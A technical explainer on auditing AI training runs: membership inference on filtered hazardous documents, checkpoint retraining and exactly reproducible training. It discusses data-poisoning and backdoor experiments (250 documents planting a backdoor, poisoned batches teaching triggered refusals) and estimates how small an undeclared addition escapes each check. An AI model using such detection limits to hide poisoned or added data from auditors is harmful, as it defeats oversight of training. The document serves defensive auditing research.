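The documents that a safety filter removed give an auditor a list of suspects. If the developer has kept them, the auditor can test the model on each one and judge from the model's behaviour whether the document was in its training data, which researchers call membership inference. For a single document the answer is usually little better than a guess, but combining weak evidence from hundreds or thousands of documents can give a reliable answer.

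The auditor can find only documents that are on the list. The list omits any that the filter never scanned or failed to flag, and a rewritten version of a listed document may not match the listed text.

### How reference models help

A low loss on a document is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because some documents are easy to predict without training on them. The auditor needs to know what the loss would have been if the document had been left out of the training data.

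Reference models provide an estimate. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the tester trains many models in the same way as the model under test, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. About half of these models have therefore trained on any given document. The tester fits one normal curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the loss of the model under test:

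Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(loss on *x*) / *p*_out(loss on *x*).

Suppose the average loss on a document is 2.95 with training and 3.00 without, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the loss in the model under test is 2.94, the score is about 2, so this loss is twice as likely if the model trained on the document. (These numbers are invented.)

The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

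*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) explains that reference models magnify the difference between seen and unseen text, but only if they closely resemble the model under test. An auditor with a transcript has the developer's code, settings and declared data, and so could build unusually good reference models. But each would take about as much compute to train as the original. The full version of LiRA would also require training half of them, on average, on each hazardous document, which an auditor has good reason to avoid.

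### Results from more than 4,000 models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small reference models on web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Most experiments used 128 reference models, and the largest models were trained on about 20 billion tokens.

In ordinary training, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was highest, at 0.699, for the model with 85 million weights, and was 0.553 for the one with 1 billion. The AUC did not fall steadily with size, since the model with 489 million weights scored 0.547 and the one with 604 million scored 0.654. When Hayes and colleagues trained all sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, the test worked better on larger models. So a bigger model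 trained on proportionally more text may be harder or easier to audit.

Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored as most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million weights, 287 were not in it. Repeating the test on models trained with different random samples also changed how LiRA classified many documents.

Repeating the training data made detection easier. A model with 44 million weights reached an AUC of 0.620 when trained with one pass through its data, and 0.744 when trained with two passes through half the data. In a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. The larger model's figures are not directly comparable with the one-pass results, because its learning rate was very different. A model of the same size in the one-pass experiments reached about 0.68.

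Documents seen late in training were easier to identify than those seen early. The most easily identified documents also tended to be longer and contain more unusual words. Technical papers may therefore be easier to identify, though Hayes and colleagues did not test hazardous subjects separately.

### How weak signals add up

An auditor usually wants to know whether the developer used a substantial part of the list, which does not require deciding whether each document was used. Averaging the scores of many documents cancels much of the random variation and keeps any shift the scores share.

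The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the scores of seen and unseen documents follow normal curves with equal spread. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is then

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.699 gives a distance of 0.74, and an AUC of 0.553 gives 0.19.

The average score of *n* independent documents has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. To accuse only one honest developer in 1,000, the auditor sets the threshold 3.09 of these standard deviations above the average for unseen documents. To catch 90 percent of real cases, the average for used documents must lie another 1.28 above the threshold. Together this requires *d*√*n* ≥ 4.37, or

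*n* ≥ (4.37/*d*)².

The table applies the formula to the one-pass results of Hayes and colleagues.

| Model size, in weights | AUC | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 | 180 |
| 85 million | 0.699 | 35 |
| 140 million | 0.683 | 42 |
| 302 million | 0.689 | 39 |
| 489 million | 0.547 | 690 |
| 604 million | 0.654 | 61 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 | 540 |

The documents averaged about 400 tokens, so 35 documents contain about 14,000 tokens and 540 contain about 216,000. Both totals are far below the 245 million tokens that the memorization test missed. The limit is also a number of documents rather than a share of the corpus, so a larger corpus raises it only if the AUC falls.

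The calculation is an illustration, and most of its assumptions favour the auditor. It assumes that the developer used every document on the list word for word, and that the auditor knows the precise average score of comparable unseen documents. If the auditor has to estimate that average from a sample no larger than the list, the numbers double, to 70 and 1,080.

The assumption of independence may fail, because documents on one subject share vocabulary, and random differences between training runs can move their scores together. If the scores of every two listed documents have a correlation of just 0.01, 540 documents provide only as much evidence as about 84 independent ones, and no list, however long, provides more than 100 independent documents would. A shift that also affects the comparison documents cancels out.

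The AUCs in the table also come from tests with 128 reference models. For the model with 140 million weights, LiRA scored 0.678 with 64 reference models and 0.594 with four. By the formula, that drop in AUC raises the number of documents required from about 45 to 170. A rival method scored 0.643 with four reference models, which lowers the requirement to about 70.

### When the developer used only part of the list

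A filter may remove millions of documents, of which perhaps only a few thousand end up back in training. If the developer trained on a fraction *f* of the auditor's list, the average score shifts by *fd* instead of *d*. The list must then be 1/*f*² times as long for the same reliability, and it must include 1/*f* times as many documents that the developer trained on. At an AUC of 0.699, the auditor needs a list of 35 documents if the developer trained on all of them, but a list of 3,500 if the developer trained on only a tenth, or 350.

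For a list of fixed length *m*, this means that the smallest detectable number of used documents is about

*u* = (4.37/*d*) × √*m*.

| Documents on the list | Used documents needed, AUC 0.699 | Used documents needed, AUC 0.553 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 | 730 |
| 100,000 | 1,900 | 7,300 |
| 10 million | 19,000 | 73,000 |
| 35 million | 35,000 | 137,000 |

The last row is for a list of about as many documents as O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed from the main stage of training. An auditor who tested that whole list would miss several thousand hazardous documents. The filter matched technical terms, so most of the documents it removed were probably harmless, and a shorter list of the most dangerous ones would make a better test.

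Averages also work badly when a few used documents stand out from the rest, as they may if the model saw them many times. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks out individual documents and controls how many of the picks are wrong. It compares each suspect's loss, or another score, with those of known unseen documents and records the share of unseen documents that score at least as low. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for suspects the model never saw and gather near 0 for those it trained on. The number of shares close to 1 therefore gives an estimate of how much of the list the developer did not use, which the method takes into account when deciding which documents to name.

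In one test, the limit on wrongly named documents was 5 percent on average, and 4.94 percent of the named documents were wrong. An earlier method had an error rate of 13.11 percent. An honest developer has used none of the suspect documents, so any document the auditor names is a mistake, and a 5 percent limit allows this to happen in up to 5 percent of audits of honest developers. An auditor who wants to falsely accuse only one in 1,000 would have to set a much stricter limit, and would then find fewer of the documents that other developers used.

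### Group tests on larger models

Two studies tested groups of documents on Pythia models, which have public training data and are larger than the models of Hayes and colleagues. Neither study trained its own reference models.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined ten simple measures, such as loss and how far a standard program can compress the text. For scientific papers from arXiv, the AUC in the model with 6.9 billion weights was 0.528 for single passages and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. By the formula, 500 independent passages with an AUC of 0.528 each would give 0.94, very close to the measured value. The match may be partly luck, because another table in the paper gives 0.557 for single passages, from which the formula would predict nearly perfect separation.

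The formula is less accurate for whole papers. Their AUC of 0.697 implies that 35 papers should be enough for a reliable verdict, but tests on collections of a few dozen did barely better than chance. An auditor planning a test should therefore use the more cautious figure for passages, which is about 1,900 at an AUC of 0.528.

If scores are normally distributed, a test with an AUC of 0.943 catches only about 20 percent of real cases when the auditor may wrongly accuse just one honest developer in 1,000. Results also varied with the kind of text. The AUC was 0.551 for collections of 500 court opinions and 0.497 for collections of computer code from GitHub. Puerto and colleagues conclude that combining documents works only if the AUC for passages exceeds about 0.51. By the formula, an auditor would need about 15,000 independent passages at 0.51, so this threshold seems to reflect the size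 of their collections.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, got more consistent results. They combined 52 measures, used some of the documents to learn which measures were informative, and compared the average scores of the remaining suspect and unseen documents. With 1,000 documents, the test recognised the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained. About 100 documents were enough for more than half of the parts. The test gave no false alarms when both groups were unseen.

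The threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 10 percent. By the formula, lowering that to 0.1 percent would require about three times as many documents for the same detection rate, or roughly 3,000 instead of 1,000. But many of the results were far clearer than the threshold required, so some kinds of text would need fewer. The test worked better on larger models and on models whose training data still contained duplicates.

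Given the two studies, a test with hundreds to a few thousand documents could plausibly work, at least for models of this size when the developer used the whole list. The studies do not support the table's lowest figures of 35 to 60.

### Finding documents for comparison

A group test magnifies any difference between the suspect and comparison documents, including differences unrelated to training. Early studies underestimated this problem. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reported an AUC of 0.86 for books and 0.68 for scientific papers, but all its unseen documents became available only after the model's release. Newer texts differ in topics and style, and a test can detect those differences instead of whether the model was trained on the documents.

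Maini and colleagues showed this for a well-known test that had scored about 0.7 on older and newer Wikipedia articles. When they replaced the older articles with unseen ones from the same period, so that the model had trained on neither group, the test still scored about 0.7. When seen and unseen articles came from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured their 4.94 percent error rate on the same set of older and newer articles, so their method may identify fewer documents in a real audit.

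The formula shows that a small mismatch between the suspect and comparison documents can produce a false accusation. Suppose the suspect documents are slightly easier to predict, giving an AUC of 0.528 between the two groups even if the model had been trained on neither. With 1,000 documents, the difference between the averages would cross the auditor's threshold about half the time, so the auditor would accuse about one honest developer in two while believing the rate was one in 1,000.

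Some mismatches are much larger. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) compared general questions with mathematics problems, and a loss-based test separated them with an AUC of 0.949, although the model had trained on neither. Accuracy also fell when the threshold was set on a different kind of text from the one being tested. For computer code, it averaged 70 percent with a threshold set on other code and 59 percent with one set on mathematics.

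To test a list of hazardous papers, the auditor would need papers the model was not trained on that cover the same subjects, date from the same years and have a similar style. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use their own unpublished drafts. A regulator might be able to collect unpublished reports on dual-use biology, but probably not thousands. Hayes and colleagues say that setting a reliable false alarm rate in practice is an unresolved problem, because it requires data and cooperation from several parties.

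### What a checkpoint from before training adds

An auditor with a transcript has an advantage over someone who can test only the finished model, because the auditor can use the checkpoint saved just before a segment as a reference model instead of training one. The auditor then measures how much the loss on each suspect document changes over the segment, much as Choi and colleagues do for declared documents.

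The approach is already in use for fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its checkpoint from before fine-tuning to isolate what fine-tuning changed. The method needs one calculation with each model per document, while two older methods need about 42 and 101.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on different numbers of examples. To measure how much the original model helps as a reference, they tried to recognise the examples the fine-tuned model had seen, first without the original and then with it.

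| Training examples | AUC, final model alone | AUC, with the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1 million | 0.62 | 0.70 |

By the formula, the earlier checkpoint cuts the number of documents needed from about 100 to 35 with a million examples. Models from another developer were slightly better references, with an AUC of up to 0.74. An auditor can therefore use several references, including other public models, provided those models were not trained on the suspect documents.

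Despite this benefit, detection became harder as the amount of training data grew. In the study's main test, which used more than 2 million fine-tuning examples followed by two further stages of post-training, the best of 13 methods averaged an AUC of 0.558 without a reference model. One method's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 examples to 0.517 with a million. Post-training differs from pretraining in its data and learning rates, so these results do not apply directly to pretraining. The closest evidence from pretraining comes from Lesci and colleagues, who compared neighbouring Pythia checkpoints and detected the effect of recent training with 100 sequences from each stretch of training.

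Checkpoints also help because the auditor can test for a document soon after the model may have been trained on it. In *Hubble*, models given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed signs of memorizing them by the end, so testing only the final model would have missed the texts.

Testing every segment raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run. To keep that chance at one honest run in 1,000, an auditor needs about 40 percent more documents per test with 18 segments, and about 60 percent more with 100. Documents that return to training by accident may be scattered over the whole run. Each segment then contains only a small part of the list, so the auditor should also combine the results across segments.

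An auditor who compares checkpoints still needs matched documents that the model never saw. If the training data between two checkpoints contains a lot of permitted biology, the loss may fall on all biology papers, including unseen ones. The auditor has to compare the fall on the suspect documents with the fall on the matched ones to tell whether the model trained on the suspects or only improved at biology in general.

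### Why repetition both teaches and exposes

*Hubble* measures most clearly how the number of copies affects detection. It assigned texts at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the seen and unseen texts differed only by chance. The table shows the AUC of a simple loss test, without reference models, on its model with 8 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula again gives the number of documents needed.

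| Copies of each text | AUC, book passages | Documents needed | AUC, biographies | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | about 1,000 | 0.538 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 480 | 0.652 | 63 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 25 | 0.897 | 6 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The figures for a single copy are uncertain. In the same test on a model that had trained on none of these texts, the passages in the one-copy group still scored 0.522, apparently because they happened to be a little easier to predict. If that accounts for part of the 0.539, the auditor might need several thousand passages instead of 1,000.

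Detection also depends on model size. The book passages that appeared 16 times had an AUC of 0.732 in the large model and 0.552 in a model with 1 billion weights trained on the same corpus. The larger model also learned more from the same number of copies, so the signal and the learning both increased with size.

Learning and detectability do not rise at exactly the same rate, because a model can begin to learn from a text before an auditor can tell from that text alone that it was in the training data. In a version of the large model trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of questions. With 16 copies of a biography, the model could almost always choose a missing detail when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

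Repetition helps the auditor more when a single document repeats than when different documents repeat the same fact. Suppose a model needs 300 exposures to learn a fact. If one listed document provides all 300, testing that document alone will almost certainly reveal it. If 300 different documents each state the fact once, the auditor has to rely on the group test. That test would detect them easily at an AUC of 0.699, but only about one time in four at 0.539, even if the list contained nothing else.

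The second case is closer to ordinary pretraining, because many developers remove duplicates from their corpora. This reduces what a model memorizes from any one document, and it also removes the repeated copies that would have made an excluded document easy to find.

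## What retraining part of the run reveals about added data

Training on undeclared text changes a model's weights, so an auditor can look for the effect of added data without having a copy of it. The auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, trains on the declared data with the declared code and settings, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than the hardware could cause, something other than the declared training must have changed the weights.

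An auditor can repeat a short stretch of training almost exactly by starting from the same checkpoint and using the same series of batches. The comparison needs this shared starting point because two full runs that start from different random weights end in different, equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, so there is no single correct result to compare against.

### The reproduction error

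Write *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ for the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of segment *i*, and *Ŵ*ᵢ for the weights the auditor gets by retraining. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch with a reproduction error from earlier research on verifying training:

*e* = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖).

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The denominator is the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. Dividing by it makes segments comparable, because weights move further when the learning rate is high.

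In an invented example, the weights moved 100 units in the developer's run and 98 in the auditor's, and the two end points are 12 units apart. The error is 12/99, or about 0.12. The transcript is probably false if honest repeats of this segment usually give an error of 0.02, but the auditor has learned nothing if they usually give 0.12. Choi and colleagues therefore use the distances between repeated runs on the declared data to set a tolerance *ε* that an honest segment stays below with a probability above 1 − *δ*.

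### How hardware noise hides added data

The noise floor comes from rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of their sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training computation, add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different GPUs group them differently.

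In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, random seed and data order. The weights drifted further apart as training went on. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, so an auditor with the developer's equipment may face much less noise. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed some of its predicted tokens. The split changed 18 times as many tokens with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one, so the low-precision formats that developers use to save money may raise the noise floor.

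A simple model shows how noise and added text combine. Write *n* for the typical error between honest runs and *s* for the shift that the added text causes, in the same units. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the auditor measures about

*e* ≈ √(*n*² + *s*²).

The auditor detects the addition when *e* exceeds the tolerance. This happens about half the time when the shift *s* equals √(*ε*² − *n*²). The table gives this shift for some invented values.

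| Typical honest error | Tolerance | Shift noticed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0 | any |

In the second row, the auditor can notice a shift a quarter the size of the noise, because honest errors hardly vary and the auditor can set a tight tolerance. The model leaves out how small differences grow during training, whether they come from noise or added text. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the same data moved the weights much further apart than changing the GPU did, so hardware noise does not hide every change in the data. But a few added documents change only a few batches, not every batch as reordering does.

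An auditor needs many honest runs to set a tolerance that rarely raises false alarms. If the tolerance is the largest error from *m* honest runs, the next honest run will exceed it with probability 1/(*m* + 1). The false alarm rate is therefore one in five with four runs, and lowering it to one in 100 takes 99 runs. If each run retrains one of 18 equal segments, 99 runs take 5.5 times as much computation as the original training. The auditor can use far fewer runs by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, but the calculated false alarm rate may be wrong if that assumption is false.

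### Unusually large weight changes

Retraining even one segment out of 18 takes almost 6 percent of the original computation. Choi and colleagues therefore first calculate ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖, the distance the weights moved in each segment, which requires only the checkpoints. Extra text usually means extra updates, so the weights should move farther in a segment with added data than in neighbouring segments.

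Added data should change how far the weights move only slightly, unless the addition is large. If all updates pointed in the same direction, 5 percent more updates would move the weights 5 percent further. If their directions were unrelated, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of updates, so 5 percent more would add only 2.5 percent. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor would fill 85 percent of one batch in the GPT-2 run, where a segment has 1,000 batches. They would add less than 0.1 percent to the distance, which an auditor could notice only if the distances for neighbouring honest segments differed by even less.

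An auditor also learns little from the distance if the developer skipped as much declared text as it added. The auditor should therefore also run the memorization test, which puts an upper bound on how much declared text the developer could have skipped.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a similar signal on single updates. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and ranked the updates by how unusual their changes in loss and weights were. The most unusual group included nine of the 15 updates with an altered learning rate, but only one of the 15 skipped updates. They did not test added documents. They use the ranking only to choose which updates to repeat, and they accept or reject an update based on the result of repeating it.

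### The additions tested so far

Choi and colleagues used the weight-change check and retraining to look for the GPT-2 additions that the memorization test had missed. They also added text to the first, middle or last segment of a training run for a Pythia model with 70 million weights. The table gives the size of each addition in tokens and compares it with the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents. The Pythia figure assumes that a run of about 300 billion tokens was divided into 143 equal segments.

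| Model | Added text | Share of the segment | Tokens | Multiple of the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | web text from the same source | 50% | 246 million | 585 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | computer code from GitHub | 5% | 24.6 million | 58 |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | text from the same source | 3.1% (1/32) | 66 million | 156 |

Retraining distinguished the altered segments from honest repeats in both models. The weight-change check showed spikes at the altered GPT-2 segments. In the Pythia run, Choi and colleagues point out only the spike in the middle of training. The first and last segments each have only one neighbour, which may make a spike harder to recognise there.

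These are the smallest additions tested, and retraining may well detect much smaller ones. Four random seeds for GPT-2 and five for Pythia are also too few to measure the rates of detection and false alarms, so the results do not establish a detection limit.

In the GPT-2 run, 250 documents fill slightly less than one batch, so they add roughly one update to a segment of 1,000. By a rough calculation, that update moves the weights by 0.1 percent of the segment's total distance if all the updates point the same way, and by about 3 percent if their directions are unrelated. The second row of the noise table gives 0.025, or 2.5 percent, which is just below the 3 percent figure but far above the 0.1 percent. Retraining might therefore reveal enough text for a simple backdoor in a small run with closely spaced checkpoints, if honest runs agree very well. No published experiment has tested this.

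Choi and colleagues also suggest an option for auditors who lack the hardware to retrain a whole segment. The auditor could choose a segment, ask the developer to retrain it on its own computers while saving the weights more often, and then repeat the procedure on the shorter pieces. The closer checkpoints would also leave less time for noise to build up within each piece.

### Repeating single updates

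*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the retrained part of the run to a single update. In its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor checks updates during training and so catches false ones early. The auditor starts from the same weights as the developer and repeats the update on the batch the developer declared. To save computation, the auditor changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. If the distance between the auditor's last layer and the developer's exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the update. The threshold is a quantile of the distances between honest repeats, for example the value that 99 percent of them stay below.

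Seddik and colleagues tested this during the fine-tuning of four chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The developer declared a clean batch of 16,384 tokens but had replaced some of the examples with poisoned ones that taught the model to refuse ordinary requests containing a trigger. The table shows how often the models refused such requests when 10 percent of the batch was poisoned, alongside the smallest poisoned share that clearly showed in the last layer.

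| Model | Triggered requests refused, 10% poisoned | Smallest share visible in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 56% | 50% |
| Falcon-3, 1 billion | 43% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 16% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 25% | 10% |

The refusal rates are averages over runs that varied widely, by 31 points in either direction for Llama. With clean batches, all four models refused less than 3 percent of the time. So for Llama, the last-layer check missed an amount of added data that was often enough to teach the behaviour. Also checking up to five preceding layers made the test more sensitive, most noticeably for Llama.

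In another test, the developer reported one update but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned batches. After three hidden updates, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned update, and it depended little on how much of each batch was poisoned. Extra updates are therefore easier to detect than changes within a declared batch.

Checking an update was up to three times as fast as training on it, so an auditor who checked every update would still need at least about a third of the original computation. The auditor also needs the weights from before and after each checked update, but the GPT-2 run has only one checkpoint per 1,000 updates. Even when Seddik and colleagues compared weights after two to four updates instead of one, the Llama results got worse, because the fixed early layers introduced errors that accumulated.

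The method also requires identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning. They report how much the distances grew, but not a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Larger batches are a further obstacle in pretraining. Ten percent of their batch is about 1,600 tokens, but 10 percent of a batch of 4 million tokens is 400,000, nearly as much text as all 250 poisoned documents together. A single poisoned document that slipped past a filter would make up about 0.04 percent of the 4-million-token batch, far less than any share they tested.

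### Training without a noise floor

If an auditor can repeat training bit for bit, the tolerance can be zero. One added document changes the update that uses it, so the auditor's result will almost certainly differ from the developer's. Within a retrained segment, the detection limit is therefore one document, whatever the size of the corpus.

Srivastava and colleagues got exactly matching results on the three types of GPU they used. The developer calculates with more digits than the weights need and rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the hardware differences. Occasionally two GPUs get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method gave identical weights for a small image model and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on about a million tokens of Shakespeare.

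Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storing the rounding records is a bigger problem, because they took 18 to 22 megabytes per GPT-2 update of only 512 tokens. At that rate, the 8.8-billion-token run of Choi and colleagues would need 300 to 400 terabytes. The auditor used only about 20 of the recorded decisions per update, but nobody can yet predict which ones those will be. Srivastava and colleagues left multi-GPU training to future work.

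If training is exactly repeatable, both sides can also find the update where their results first differ. They compare hashes of the weights from the middle of the disputed segment, then from the middle of the half where the difference begins, and so on. Ten comparisons narrow 1,000 updates down to one.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a whole pretraining run exactly reproducible in *OPEN-1B*. Their software performs every sum in the same order on every supported chip, so it needs no rounding records. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about four weeks. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 updates and a hash for every update. Anyone can repeat an update on a single NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or a CPU, and check the result against the published hash.

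The hash covers the weights, the batches, the gradients and the running averages that the training program keeps. Because the program rounds the weights to 16 bits, the effect of one document in a batch of 4.7 million tokens might occasionally disappear from the weights, but the batches and the more precise running averages would still differ.

A typical update took 28 seconds on the 48 GPUs, or about 22 minutes on one GPU working at the same rate. To check one particular update, an auditor may first have to repeat up to 99 others from the last checkpoint, and 100 updates take about a day and a half on one GPU. Saving the full state after every update would avoid this repetition but take about 1.3 petabytes of storage instead of 13 terabytes. One GPU would need almost four years to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few updates.

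### What exact reproducibility costs

Even without the hashing, training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, and hashing every update took another 5 to 21 percent of the time. The slowdown depends mainly on how much the auditor's equipment may differ from the equipment used for the run. *Verde* (2025) tested an earlier version of the same software on models of up to 1 billion weights, and training took 67 to 374 percent longer.

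Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead for the 4-bit format. Sums in this format are often exact in any order, so their program checks which results are certain to be exact and recalculates only the others. It always calculates some operations exactly. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 updates on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical results. They also cite an overhead of only 2 percent for Megatron Core, a training library that repeats runs exactly if the setup stays the same.

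| System | Results stay identical across | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, cited by Rhyner and colleagues | repeated runs on the same setup | 1.02 times |
| Rhyner and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD chips, different numbers of chips | 1.1 to 1.6 times for larger inputs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| *Verde* | different types of GPU | 1.7 to 4.7 times |
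| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the systems use different number formats and baselines. The first row matters most for an auditor who can work on the developer's computers or identical ones, since exact repetition then adds very little overhead. Xia and colleagues offer some evidence that exact repetition also works for larger models. They repeated 2,100 updates on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit, but they used a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

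Opinions differ on whether developers will accept exactly repeatable training. *OVIG* (2026) considers it hard to deploy in systems tuned for speed. It proposes that the auditor compare gradients, the adjustments calculated from each batch, and tolerate the differences that hardware produces even when the developer is honest. Any such tolerance raises the detection limit above zero again. *DASH* (2026) describes exact repeatability as increasingly standard in industry, even though it can cut training speed by as much as 38 percent. It presents faster methods for one of the slowest steps. Repeatability also helps developers find faults in their own training runs. *OpGuard*, a University of Michigan and ByteDance project by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares runs bit by bit for this purpose, because loss curves are too noisy to show where two runs diverged.

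### What a mismatch means

Zhou and colleagues note that software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a training run without being noticed until much later. With a tolerance of zero, one such glitch in an honest run produces the same alarm as an added document. The auditor can repeat the update to rule out an error of their own, but can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the developer's run had a fault or used other text. The rate of false alarms therefore depends on how reliable the developer's machines are.

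A match covers only the updates that the auditor repeated, so the choice of segments still matters. It also shows only that the declared data produced the weights. Xia and colleagues exclude declared harmful data from their scope, because training on it passes the audit. To check a filtering claim, the auditor still has to search the declared corpus for hazardous documents, but for every segment that matched exactly, that search covers all the text the model saw in that segment.

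## Worked example: three sizes of addition against each audit

The sufficient amounts and the detection limits come from experiments on runs of very different sizes, so it helps to apply them all to one run. Take a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, the largest size at which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every 2.6 billion tokens, which gives 100 equal segments. With batches of 4 million tokens, each segment has 650 updates and the whole run has 65,000. (The checkpoints and the batch size are invented.)

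### Three additions to one run

The smallest addition is the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. The second is meant to teach the model 100 facts, with 1,000 exposures per fact and one document of 1,680 tokens per exposure. The accuracy of Gaber and colleagues' models leveled off at about 1,000 exposures per fact. The third is 300 million tokens of text on one subject, the high estimate for a hazardous capability.

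| Addition | Documents | Tokens | Share of a segment, if all in one | Share of each segment, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 250 | 0.42 million | 0.016% | 0.00016% |
| 100 facts | 100,000 | 168 million | 6.5% | 0.065% |
| Text on one subject | about 179,000 | 300 million | 11.5% | 0.115% |

The figure for the facts is on the high side, since 300 exposures per fact would bring the total to about 50 million tokens. The last two columns are extremes, and a real addition could fall anywhere between them. Souly and colleagues placed their documents at random, which in this run would put at least one document in about 92 of the 100 segments. They did not test whether 250 documents in a single segment would leave the same backdoor at the end of training.

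The smallest additions that Choi and colleagues detected by retraining were 5 percent of a segment in GPT-2 and 3.1 percent in a Pythia model. If each addition in this example falls entirely in one segment, the facts and the subject text both exceed these shares, but the 250 documents are about 190 times smaller than the Pythia addition. If each is spread evenly across the segments, the amount per segment is smaller than the Pythia addition by a factor of 27 for the subject text, 48 for the facts, and about 19,000 for the 250 documents.

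Even the favourable comparisons come from models less than a hundredth the size of this one. The Pythia segments were about as long as the ones here, roughly 2.1 billion tokens, but the Pythia model had only 70 million weights, compared with 13 billion here. Training the larger model takes many more chips, which could raise the noise floor, so a share that stood out clearly in the small model might not stand out in this one.

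### How the auditor picks segments to retrain

Retraining all 100 segments would take as much computation as the original run. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a combined protocol, in which cheap checks and a random draw decide which segments the auditor retrains. The auditor first confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question and that the starting weights follow from the declared dataset. The auditor then goes through the segments and lists each one that fails any of these checks:

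- The model's losses on a sample of documents fit the declared order.
- The memorization test limits how much declared text the developer could have skipped.
- The validation loss changes smoothly.
- The weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.

The auditor adds some randomly chosen segments to the list, then retrains every segment on it. Choi and colleagues treat a result outside the tolerance as strong evidence, but not proof, of a false transcript. They suggest retraining that segment several more times to see whether the reported checkpoint is a clear outlier.

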